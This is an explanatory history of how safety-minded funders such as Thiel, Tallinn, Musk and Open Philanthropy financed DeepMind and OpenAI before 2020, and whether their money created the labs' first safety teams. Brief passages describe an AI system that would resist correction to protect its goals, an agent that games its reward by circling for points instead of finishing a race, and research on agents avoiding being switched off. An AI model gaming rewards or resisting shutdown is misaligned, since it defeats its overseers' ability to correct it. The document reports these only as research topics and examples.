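# Safety-motivated investors and donors behind DeepMind and OpenAI before 2020

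## The question and how to test it

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories whose founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and added a for-profit arm in March 2019. By the end of 2016, both laboratories had a safety team, meaning a few researchers assigned to keep AI systems under control and doing what people intend.

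Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had much to sell before 2020, and some of the people who financed them had said that advanced AI might be very dangerous. Their money may explain why the first safety teams existed, but it is hard to tell how far. Other backers gave money for different reasons, some of the founders shared the worry about AI, and money given to a laboratory does not necessarily reach its safety researchers.

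### The worry and the people who spread it

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophe, through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was an early center for the subject and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of the ideas behind the worry were older, as the chronology *Timeline of AI safety* records. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Together, these ideas suggest that a mistake in such a system's goals could be very hard to correct, because the system would have a reason to resist correction.

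The same chronology lists the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders of this small field before 2013. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that Tallinn had been a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant. DeepMind's founders had a link to the same circle through Legg, who had won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute.

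The audience grew quickly after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. That October Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the problem, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. In February Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By December Musk and Altman were co-chairs of OpenAI.

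### Money and safety hires up to 2019

- 2010 to 2014: DeepMind sold shares to venture investors. Tallinn's fund ended up with about 1% of the company, by his own account in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.
- January 2014: Google announced that it had acquired DeepMind, and set up an AI ethics board at the same time.
- December 2015: OpenAI launched with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Thiel and other backers, as OpenAI (2015) announced.
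- 2016: Musk began paying OpenAI $5 million a quarter. His donations came to about $38 million by September 2020, according to a January 2026 court order, FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*.
- June 2016: Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute prepared to present a method for interrupting AI agents safely, described in Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016).
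- August 2016: Dario Amodei, a main co-author of the research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", joined OpenAI from Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him.
- Late 2016: DeepMind hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group. Business Insider could not establish when the group had formed.
- 2017: Paul Christiano joined OpenAI, where he led research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) until 2021, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) recounts. In March the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, with a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky.
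- February 2018: Musk left OpenAI's board, though he went on paying for its office.
- March 2019: OpenAI created its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, with around 100 staff working on capabilities, safety and policy. Early investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, according to OpenAI (2019).
- July 2019: Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in that arm.

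### Two explanations

A safety-motivated funder is an investor or donor who cited concern about AI risk as a reason for the funding, at the time or later. The funder explanation is the claim that early safety teams existed because people who worried about AI risk paid for them. The main alternative is the product-demand explanation, that laboratories did safety research because customers needed reliable products. Laboratories may also have hired safety researchers to protect their reputation, to attract recruits, to prepare for expected regulation, or because their founders believed in the work.

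The two explanations differ most clearly on timing. If customers were the cause, safety hires should appear alongside products, or at least once a laboratory expects serious customers. If worried funders were the cause, the hires should follow their money and could come years before anything is on sale. OpenAI's dates are hard to explain by customer demand. It released its first commercial product, a service that let developers build applications on its language models, in June 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*; OpenAI, 2020). Amodei had joined almost four years earlier. As late as March 2019, OpenAI described itself as focusing exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products".

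A weaker form of the product-demand explanation is still consistent with those dates, because a laboratory can prepare for customers it expects to have later. DeepMind is also a less clear case, because from 2014 it had a parent company that could use its work. By the time of the late-2016 hires, its software had already helped Google cut its electricity bill.

If the funder explanation is right, a good part of the money for safety salaries should have come from people who cared about AI risk. If the product-demand explanation is right, it should have come from sales, or from a parent company or investors expecting sales. OpenAI's early backers don't all fit one explanation. Those listed at its launch included Musk and Altman, but also Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, and Infosys, a technology services company. In 2016 Microsoft supplied computing power at a discount in return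 for being mentioned as a sponsor.

The research should differ too. Staff whose funders feared advanced AI would be expected to study problems that grow with a system's abilities, such as whether an agent learns to avoid being switched off, and staff working for customers to study faults in systems already in use. Leike gave an example of the first kind of problem in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). OpenAI researchers had trained an agent to race a boat in a video game, where it earned points for hitting buoys along the course. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to circle in a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, collecting points without finishing. That is harmless in a game, but a more capable system with a badly specified goal could do serious damage.

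Even so, research topics alone are poor evidence, because a reward that misses the designer's intention is a nuisance in a product as well as a danger in an advanced system. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, described "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, from cleaning robots upwards. Researchers at the two laboratories, including Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, also wrote a paper together on training agents from human preferences, which appears in the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). The method works because people can often judge a result they could not produce. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated figure has done one. Work of this sort later became a standard way of training commercial chatbots,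 so a topic that looks like product work in hindsight may have begun as a response to AI risk.

### How money can carry a concern for safety

A worried investor can buy shares, but the company receives the money only if the shares are new, as they are in a funding round. Investors label successive rounds Series A, B, C and so on. Shares usually carry votes, and a large holder may also get an investor director, a company director whom investors appoint or who represents them on the board. Tallinn described a further purpose in 2023, when he told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". On this reasoning, indifferent investors cannot use the shares that worried investors hold to press for speed or profit. The effect is small if the company can sell more shares to both, and the worried investor loses those votes when somebody buys the whole company.

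Donors to a nonprofit get no shares. They can give general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, or an earmarked grant, which it may spend only on a stated purpose. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and the board seat. Tallinn offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but contributed no money.

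A board seat gives its holder information and a vote on decisions that a research grant would not influence, including the choice of chief executive. The other directors can still outvote one director every time, so the director's influence depends on the rest of the board and on how closely the director follows the work.

Several of these arrangements make the money harder to trace. Some pledges never become contributions. A nonprofit's Form 990, its public US tax return, shows income, spending and top salaries, so pledges can be compared with the money received. Donors may also give through intermediaries, so OpenAI often received payments from an institution rather than directly from the person who had decided to give. Musk's first gifts went through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts for a project without tax-exempt status of its own. Later he used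 donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes.

### Why a gift may add nothing to safety

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $20 million next year, including $2 million on safety, and a donor worried about safety gives it $10 million for general support. If the gift only replaces $10 million that other backers would have supplied, the budget does not change and the safety team still gets $2 million. If the gift instead adds to the budget and the laboratory continues to spend a tenth of its budget on safety, the safety team gains $1 million and the other departments gain $9 million.

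A grant earmarked for safety can raise safety spending by less than the amount of the grant. If a laboratory has already set aside $2 million for safety and receives a $2 million safety grant, it can move its own money to something else, unless the terms forbid it. If the grant is $5 million, the laboratory must spend at least $5 million on safety, so its safety spending rises by between $3 million and $5 million. In general, if the laboratory would have spent *S* on safety anyway and the donor earmarks *E*, the increase is between *E* − *S* (or zero, if *S* is larger) and *E*.

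The result changes again if the laboratory could not have opened without the donor. The donor's effect then includes all $2 million of the laboratory's safety spending and the $18 million it spends on everything else, including work that makes AI more powerful.

### Four tests for each funder

Was AI risk a documented motive at the time? Statements from before or during the payments deserve more weight than later ones, because people can reinterpret their past actions once a subject becomes important. Open Philanthropy clearly meets this test, because its 2017 grant page placed the gift within its programme on risks from advanced AI. Tallinn made his remark about displacing other money nine years after Google bought DeepMind, so it needs support from earlier evidence. Musk had voiced his fears about AI before OpenAI existed, but according to the order on FindLaw, the founders also wanted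 "someone other than Google" to develop AGI, so rivalry was also part of the motive.

The wording of an announcement can vary between copies. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch press release with the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

To test whether the sum was large relative to the laboratory's budget, we can compare the money received in a year with the laboratory's spending that year. OpenAI's $1 billion in commitments is the wrong basis for comparison, because OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. For an investor, the size of the stake also matters, because a holding of about 1% brings little formal power whatever the investor believes.

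Did the money reach safety staff? The best evidence would be a budget line for their salaries and computing, but general support rarely produces one. About a third of Musk's $38 million, for example, paid for OpenAI's office space, which safety researchers shared with everyone else in the building. Headcounts can be a rough substitute, but OpenAI's March 2019 announcement did not divide its roughly 100 staff among capabilities, safety and policy.

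The hardest test is whether the team would have existed without the money, and dates can only partly answer that. Amodei joined OpenAI about seven months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant, so the grant cannot have started the safety work there, though it may have helped the work grow. Google had owned DeepMind for more than two years when Krakovna, Leike and Ortega arrived, so any influence the early investors had on those hires must have come through the founders or the terms of the sale.

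Google Brain is a useful comparison because it belonged to Google and did not depend on outside donors. In June 2016 it released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, so at least some safety research could be done without a safety-motivated donor funding the laboratory. The paper is weaker evidence that such a laboratory could keep a safety team, because Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August. The comparison is also harder to apply to OpenAI, where Musk and Altman were founders as well as donors. Without them there might have been no laboratory, so the effect of their money cannot be fully separated from their role in founding it.

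## DeepMind's early investors: Founders Fund, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

DeepMind raised roughly £41 million by selling shares between its founding in 2010 and its sale to Google in January 2014. British companies must file their accounts and the names of their directors and shareholders with Companies House, the public register, so the payments were recorded at the time. Much less was recorded about the investors' reasons, and most of what they and the founders have said about those years comes from interviews long afterwards. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book on Hassabis and DeepMind, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. It is therefore a better source for how Hassabis now remembers the period than for what his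 backers were thinking in 2010.

### How DeepMind found Peter Thiel

Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for their first capital. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. A *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm attributes this account to Mallaby. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook. In 2006 he had put up $100,000 to match donations to the institute.

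DeepMind therefore met Thiel, its first large investor, through people who worried about AI risk, but this doesn't show that he invested because he shared their worry. The institute's audience in those years included people who were excited about superhuman AI as well as people who feared it, and Thiel's gifts are consistent with either attitude.

Thiel's known doubts were about the company's location. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports a London talk in which Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. A second *Book Review* of Mallaby's book, in the newsletter AI Book Review, says he compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. The founders eventually persuaded him to back them in London.

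### Three rounds of share sales

DeepMind issued shares on 22 December 2010 and again on 25 February 2011, according to filings at Companies House. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, became a director two days before the February issue, so the Series A probably took place that month. *Book review*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that is also about Mallaby's book, dates Thiel's investment to 2010. Both dates can be right if Thiel agreed to invest in 2010 and paid in 2011.

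Companies House's *Annual Return* (2011) contains the first full list of shareholders after that round, as of 23 September 2011. DeepMind had 6,383,752 shares, and Founders Fund was by far the most important Series A investor. Tallinn, Musk and Horizons Ventures, a venture firm that also backed DeepMind, are not on the list.

Three more share issues followed between 28 December 2011 and 24 February 2012. By September 2012 the total had reached 10,582,346 shares, and Companies House's *Annual Return* (2012) gives a purchase price of £3.5237, apparently the price in the Series B. If all the new shares sold at that price, the round raised:

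(10,582,346 − 6,383,752) × £3.5237 ≈ £14.8 million

The company's accounts provide a check because they record share premium, the amount buyers have paid above the shares' face value. For a young company, this is close to all the money investors have put in. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) report share premium of £16.7 million at the end of 2012 and £41.4 million at the end of 2013. Subtracting the Series B estimate from the 2012 figure leaves about £1.9 million for all earlier funding. The increase during 2013, about £24.7 million, is the best estimate for the Series C.

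| Round | Share issues | Estimated money raised | Known investors | New investor-side or outside directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and Series A | December 2010 and February 2011 | £1.9 million | Founders Fund, others | Luke Nosek, David Gammon (February 2011) |
| Series B | December 2011 to February 2012 | £14.8 million | Tallinn's fund, others | Jaan Tallinn (December 2011) |
| Series C | 2013 | £24.7 million | Tallinn's fund, others | Bart Swanson (June 2013) |

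These are estimates, because employees may have received some of the new shares cheaply and the company may have sold some shares between rounds. Still, the first round was clearly far smaller than the later two. The company was still issuing shares on 2 December 2013, less than two months before Google took it over.

By then there were 16,406,358 shares. Pulse gives the holdings of Founders Fund, the founders and Musk at the time of the sale, based on the register. Tallinn's figure in the table below comes from his statement that his fund ended with about 1%. The values assume that every share earned the same amount and that Google paid $600 million, the figure Pulse used.

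| Holder | Shares | Share of company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | $6 million |

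Thiel's fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of the three founders, but less than the 5,039,683 shares (30.7%) they held together. Pulse's opening sentence says that the fund owned more than all three founders, which is true only if each founder is counted separately.

### Concern or return at Founders Fund

According to the LessWrong review, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in the project, but by late 2012 he had stopped because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer accepts the complaint about expense but finds the one about being mainstream bizarre, since very few people in 2012 thought of AGI as a mainstream business.

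Both are an investor's reasons, since a high price lowers the expected return and a popular idea is less likely to be underpriced. Somebody who had bought shares to make AI safer would have had more reason to stay involved as the company grew, because its decisions would matter more and new shareholders would dilute his votes. If Founders Fund bought nothing after September 2012, its 4,490,487 shares fell from about 42% of the company at that date to 27% at the sale. Thiel apparently let the stake shrink because of the price.

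A venture fund also invests money for other people, who expect a profit. Founders Fund did very well by that standard. DeepMind's investors had paid a total of around £1.9 million by the end of the Series A, and three years later Founders Fund's stake alone was worth about $164 million.

Thiel's known reasons for investing in DeepMind concern price, location and how unfashionable the idea was. He may still have taken AI risk seriously in 2010, since he had given money to the Singularity Institute, the main organisation working on it. But that gift is evidence of what he thought of the institute. Counting Founders Fund as a safety-motivated funder of DeepMind would require some sign that the concern affected the investment, such as a condition in the deal or a remark at the time about steering the company.

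### Jaan Tallinn's worry and his shares

Tallinn has said that his fund bought DeepMind shares only in the Series B and Series C, correcting some accounts that list him with Thiel as a Series A investor. The filings are consistent with this. His name is absent from the September 2011 list of shareholders, and he joined the board on 23 December 2011, five days before the first Series B share issue, according to the list of officers at Companies House.

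The correction affects the funder explanation because DeepMind already had premises, staff and backing from Founders Fund when Tallinn invested. His money therefore cannot have enabled the company to start.

The evidence that safety motivated Tallinn is stronger, though the sources disagree about when his concern began. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn afraid of superhuman AI. Semafor dates the change to his airport meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009, almost three years before he acquired the DeepMind shares. The earlier date is much more likely, because Tallinn was already defending the Singularity Institute's arguments about the danger in 2011, before he joined DeepMind's board. He did so at length in a written debate with Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and would later sit on OpenAI's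 board. Kahn also counts Tallinn among OpenAI's early backers, although Tallinn never put money into it.

In 2012, while he was a DeepMind director, Tallinn co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Records from the time show that he was publicly worried about AI risk before he bought his DeepMind shares and while he held them.

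It doesn't show why he bought these particular shares. The evidence for his motive is his 2023 remark about displacing money that doesn't care, which Semafor sets within a strategy of putting more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. The recollection has some credibility because by then he thought the plan had failed, so he had no success to take credit for. But the remark covers many companies over more than a decade, and he may have found the general principle only after making the first few investments.

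He also probably did not displace another investor at DeepMind. His roughly 164,000 shares would have been 4% of the Series B if he had bought them all in that round, but he would have kept out an investor indifferent to safety only if DeepMind had more buyers than it needed.

DeepMind seems to have been short of investors. According to the LessWrong review, it had enough funding at first, but growing financial constraints led to its sale to Google, and Hassabis disliked how much time fundraising took. Thiel's withdrawal in late 2012 will have made the shortage worse. Tallinn's Series C money in particular probably helped DeepMind continue its general AI research. That left his own voice in the company as his remaining hope of influence.

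At the Series B price of £3.5237 a share, 1% of the company as it stood at the sale would have cost about £580,000. He paid a higher price per share for whatever part he bought in the Series C, but his total investment is unlikely to have been much above £1 million, or 2.5% of all the money DeepMind raised. Reports of the sale price ranged from $400 million to $650 million, which makes 1% worth between $4 million and $6.5 million. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gives a price that makes 1% worth £4 million and each share about £24, roughly seven times the Series B price. Concern about safety and the prospect of profit both favored investing, so we cannot tell from his decision which of them motivated him.

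### What a holder of 1% can decide

Under British company law, a shareholder with 1% can attend general meetings and vote, receive the annual accounts, and go to court if the majority treats the minority unfairly. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the votes, but the most important, such as changing the company's constitution, need at least 75%. Shareholders need a combined 5% to make the directors call a meeting, and Tallinn and Musk together had only about 4%.

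If each DeepMind share carried one vote, Founders Fund could block a change to the company's constitution at the time of the sale to Google, because it held more than a quarter of the shares. The three founders could do the same if they voted together. Founders Fund and the founders jointly held 58%, enough to pass any ordinary resolution without other shareholders' support. A 1% holder could have affected the result only in a close vote between large blocs. He also could not have stopped the sale, since venture-backed companies usually adopt a rule that lets a majority force the remaining shareholders to sell on the same terms.

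A laboratory's directors, not its shareholders, normally decide whom it hires and what its researchers study, or they leave those decisions to the chief executive. An investor with 1% of the shares and no board seat would therefore have had no formal say in whether DeepMind employed anyone to work on safety, though he could have written to Hassabis.

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board from December 2011 until 24 January 2014, when Google's people replaced all the directors. *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Future of Life Institute, calls him a former investor director of the company. Legg and Suleyman joined the board on the same day as Tallinn, and Gammon left that month. That made five directors, the three founders plus Nosek and Tallinn, so Tallinn had a fifth of the board's votes although he owned only about 1% of the company.

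A board seat was a good position for someone who wanted to raise worries from inside the company. A director can ask at every meeting what the company would do if its research succeeded, and the chief executive has to give some reply. Directors also vote on new share issues, large contracts and whether to recommend a sale.

The three founders could outvote Tallinn even without Nosek's vote. British directors must also use their own judgement and act for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole, so Tallinn could not lawfully have used his board seat to put AI safety above the company's interests. He could argue, however, that a company hoping to build something very powerful had a business interest in being able to control it.

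It is unclear how much the founders' board majority mattered, because the filings don't quite match DeepMind's description of it. A company spokesperson told the press after the sale that the founders had always held a majority. By headcount, they had one only between December 2011 and June 2013. Before that, Hassabis sat on the board with Gammon and Nosek, and after Swanson joined, the founders held three of six seats. The spokesperson's claim may still be correct, since the founders may have chosen Gammon or Swanson, or the company's rules may have given them extra votes or a casting vote in a tie. If headcount is the right measure, Tallinn, Nosek and Swanson together could have held up a decision by the founders in the last seven months before the sale, though nothing suggests that they did so over safety.

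It is also unclear why a 1% shareholder had a board seat. The timing suggests that it came with the Series B, in which case Tallinn may have represented several new investors, or the founders may have wanted him there. Semafor reports that he later led the first large funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, and argued for a particular person to join its board to represent his concerns. His share of DeepMind's funding was far smaller and gave him much less bargaining power, so any influence he had there must have depended on persuasion.

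### Elon Musk's stake

Musk held 505,051 shares through a family trust, which Companies House's *Annual Return* (2014) lists among the sellers. He was not on the September 2011 list, so he bought in after the Series A. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) puts the investment at $5 million. That is about $9.90 a share, or a little over £6 at the exchange rates of the time. This is well above the Series B price, which suggests that he bought in or around the Series C.

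In June 2014, five months after the sale, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous, and not for the return. This is the closest any of the three investors came at the time to explaining why they held DeepMind shares. The interview came before *Superintelligence* made the subject fashionable and more than a year before OpenAI was founded. However, Musk had already sold his shares, and given his wealth, he had nothing to lose by saying that he had not invested for the money.

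Taken literally, the statement describes a modest aim, which was to watch DeepMind rather than change it. Musk never sat on the company's board. The law entitled him to annual accounts, but DeepMind filed abbreviated ones, which show a balance sheet and very little about what the staff are doing. Unless a private agreement gave him more access, he would have learned about the research mainly by talking to Hassabis.

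Those conversations may have affected Musk more than DeepMind. Kahn writes that Musk's experience as an investor in the company first made him afraid of superhuman AI. In Isaacson's more detailed account, Hassabis raised the danger when the two men met, and Musk decided to invest after thinking it over. If that is right, Musk got his concern from a DeepMind founder, whereas the funder explanation requires a worried investor to have made the laboratory pay more attention to the danger than it otherwise would have. Musk's worry did have large consequences, but they came later and at OpenAI.

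### Shane Legg and safety work before the sale

Legg was worried about AI before any investor had a stake in DeepMind. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends with a warning that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and says that careful preparation might avert a disaster. In a June 2011 interview with the writer Alexander Kruel on LessWrong, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

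That interview took place four months after the Series A and half a year before Tallinn joined the board. Legg had nothing to gain from it with DeepMind's main shareholder, who had wanted an unfashionable investment and had already invested in DeepMind. If anything, publishing it was awkward for the co-founder of an AI company.

The evidence for Hassabis is weaker. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, describes safety as a founding condition for him. But Hassabis spoke to Mallaby at length more than a decade after the events, when safety had become important to every AI company's reputation. Isaacson's story about Musk offers some support, since in it Hassabis warns an investor about AI before the sale. However, no source comparable to Legg's 2011 interview records Hassabis's view when DeepMind was founded.

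DeepMind isn't known to have had a safety team while it was independent, despite its founders' and investors' concern about safety. The company had fewer than 100 people when Google bought it, and its abbreviated accounts don't divide them by task. Some of them, most obviously Legg, must have thought about safety. But the first clearly dated DeepMind safety research is Orseau's 2016 work on interrupting AI agents, and the known safety hires came later that year. When Thiel, Tallinn and Musk explained their investments, none of them mentioned asking DeepMind to hire a safety researcher. They could have asked privately, in a conversation or at a board meeting, and Tallinn would have been the most likely to do so.

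DeepMind had no safety team until after its sale, which weakens the claim that safety-motivated investors paid for the first one. In 2012 the company was training systems to play simple video games. None of them could resist being switched off, and few methods existed for studying that problem in advance, so any worried founder or director might reasonably have decided to wait.

Legg's influence is hard to separate from that of Thiel and Tallinn, because he was part of the reason they invested. He knew the circle around the Singularity Institute, and DeepMind reached Thiel through it. Tallinn belonged to the same circle, and Semafor reports that the institute introduced him to many leading people in AI. With a different chief scientist, DeepMind might have had neither man as a backer. DeepMind could therefore have had both these investors and safety research without one leading to the other.

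Without Founders Fund, DeepMind might have failed in its first year, but the fund's known reasons for investing were that the investment was cheap and unpopular. Without Tallinn, the company would have lost perhaps 2% of its money and one of five or six board votes. Musk's absence would have meant losing a larger sum, about $5 million, but no board votes. If either Tallinn or Musk had not invested, Legg would still have been a founder and, from December 2011, a director, with the same opinion of the danger from AI and a much larger stake than Tallinn's. It is difficult to say who at DeepMind would have started the safety work without Legg, or whether Tallinn could have persuaded the other founders to do it.

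Tallinn's best chance to make a difference came in January 2014, when he was still a director and DeepMind agreed to be sold to Google. The deal included an AI ethics board at Google, and Google's promise could outlast the involvement of the investors who had asked for it.

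## Google's purchase of DeepMind and who paid for its safety team

At the end of 2013, a few weeks before Google bought it, DeepMind had about £32 million in cash. In 2014, its first year under Google, it spent £38.2 million, enough to use up that cash in about ten months. DeepMind might have spent more slowly without Google, but its investors' money would probably have run out before late 2016, when it hired Krakovna, Leike and Ortega to work on safety.

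Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews. He changed his mind once large companies began competing for researchers. Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, in an auction that DeepMind had joined and quickly left. A start-up that depended on repeated funding rounds could not match such offers. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) gives a similar explanation, drawn from Mallaby's biography. It reports that Hassabis understood the race would favor companies that could afford to keep going, as Google could.

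### The rival offers and the price

Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues. DeepMind kept selling shares to investors for another year. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists share issues in March, April, June and December 2013.

DeepMind's founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use the company's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI the company built. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger personal payout than Google did but would not accept the conditions. The founders sold to Google, which accepted both.

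Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. On 26 January, Efrati (2014) put the price above $500 million in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. A day later, the AFP story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Metz and colleagues give $650 million.

Efrati's report is useful mainly because it mentions the ethics board in the same week as the sale, which shows that the founders did not make up the condition years later, when a record of caring about safety had become good for an AI company's reputation. The story that Facebook offered more comes only from much later interviews. If it is true, the founders accepted less money for themselves to get the two conditions, which is better evidence of their concern than anything they told journalists.

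### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Musk and Luke Nosek, the DeepMind director from Founders Fund, tried to raise the money to prevent the purchase. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," meaning Larry Page, Google's chief executive.

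The *Book review* on LessWrong summarizes Mallaby's account, in which Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. He failed partly because of doubts about whether he could find the money without Thiel, who had stopped investing more than a year earlier. Hassabis would also have had to give up a buyer with almost unlimited cash for one who was already running Tesla and SpaceX.

It isn't clear how much Musk opposed the sale out of fear of AI and how much out of dislike for Page's views. Page thought it would be no tragedy if machines surpassed people, and he called Musk a "specist" for preferring humans. Isaacson places that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which would make it a likely cause of his opposition. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it at a party in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. Isaacson also says that the two men had argued about the subject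 often since 2012, so Musk probably knew Page's opinion before the sale in either case.

In both accounts, Musk objects to Google as the buyer but doesn't ask it to accept safety terms or ask Hassabis to hire safety researchers. If he had succeeded, a safety-motivated funder would have owned DeepMind, which would have tested the funder explanation very directly. He got another chance two years later with OpenAI.

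### The ethics board

Metz and colleagues say that Google set up the ethics board at the founders' insistence. Tallinn was still a DeepMind director during the negotiations and may well have encouraged the founders, but the only evidence for that is his known opinions and his directorship. Nosek, the other director from the investors' side who had been there since the early rounds, was working with Musk against the deal.

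The board first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman Eric Schmidt attended, along with Musk, Reid Hoffman and a few others. Isaacson, who calls it a "safety council", writes that it never met again and that Musk thought it was a sham.

According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis invited Musk and Hoffman to the meeting in good faith, and that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to double-cross him. OpenAI launched four months after the meeting, with Musk as co-chair and Hoffman among its backers. The one-day meeting is the only clear case of a DeepMind investor keeping a formal role after the sale.

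A second arrangement may have survived longer. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hal Hodson reported that before the sale the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave an Ethics Board control over any AGI DeepMind created. One of his sources said that all three founders sat on that board, so in his account it was the founders who kept some power. The board may be a different body from the group that met at SpaceX, or the same body after the outsiders had gone. Companies House records can't settle the question, because a British company does not have to file a private contract of this kind.

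They had lost their formal power over the company itself when Google replaced all the directors in January 2014. From then on, Google could replace DeepMind's management or cut its budget, whatever the ethics board thought. The directors in the 2015 accounts were Kenneth Yi, Ronan Harris and Daniel Brunton.

The ban on military use did not last in the form the founders had wanted. By 2026 Google DeepMind was building Google's main AI models, and Google agreed to let the US Department of War use them for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the deal from inside the company, resigned and explained why in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. His campaign suggests that by then staff had no working ethics board to appeal to.

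### The safety team, 2016 to 2019

Nobody outside DeepMind seems to know exactly when its safety team began. Orseau was working on interruption by the first half of 2016, and by the end of that year Krakovna, Leike and Ortega had arrived, bringing the number of known safety researchers to at least four. Legg, the founder with the longest record of worrying about AI, was the senior figure. His name is last on the team's largest early paper, where the most senior author is usually listed.

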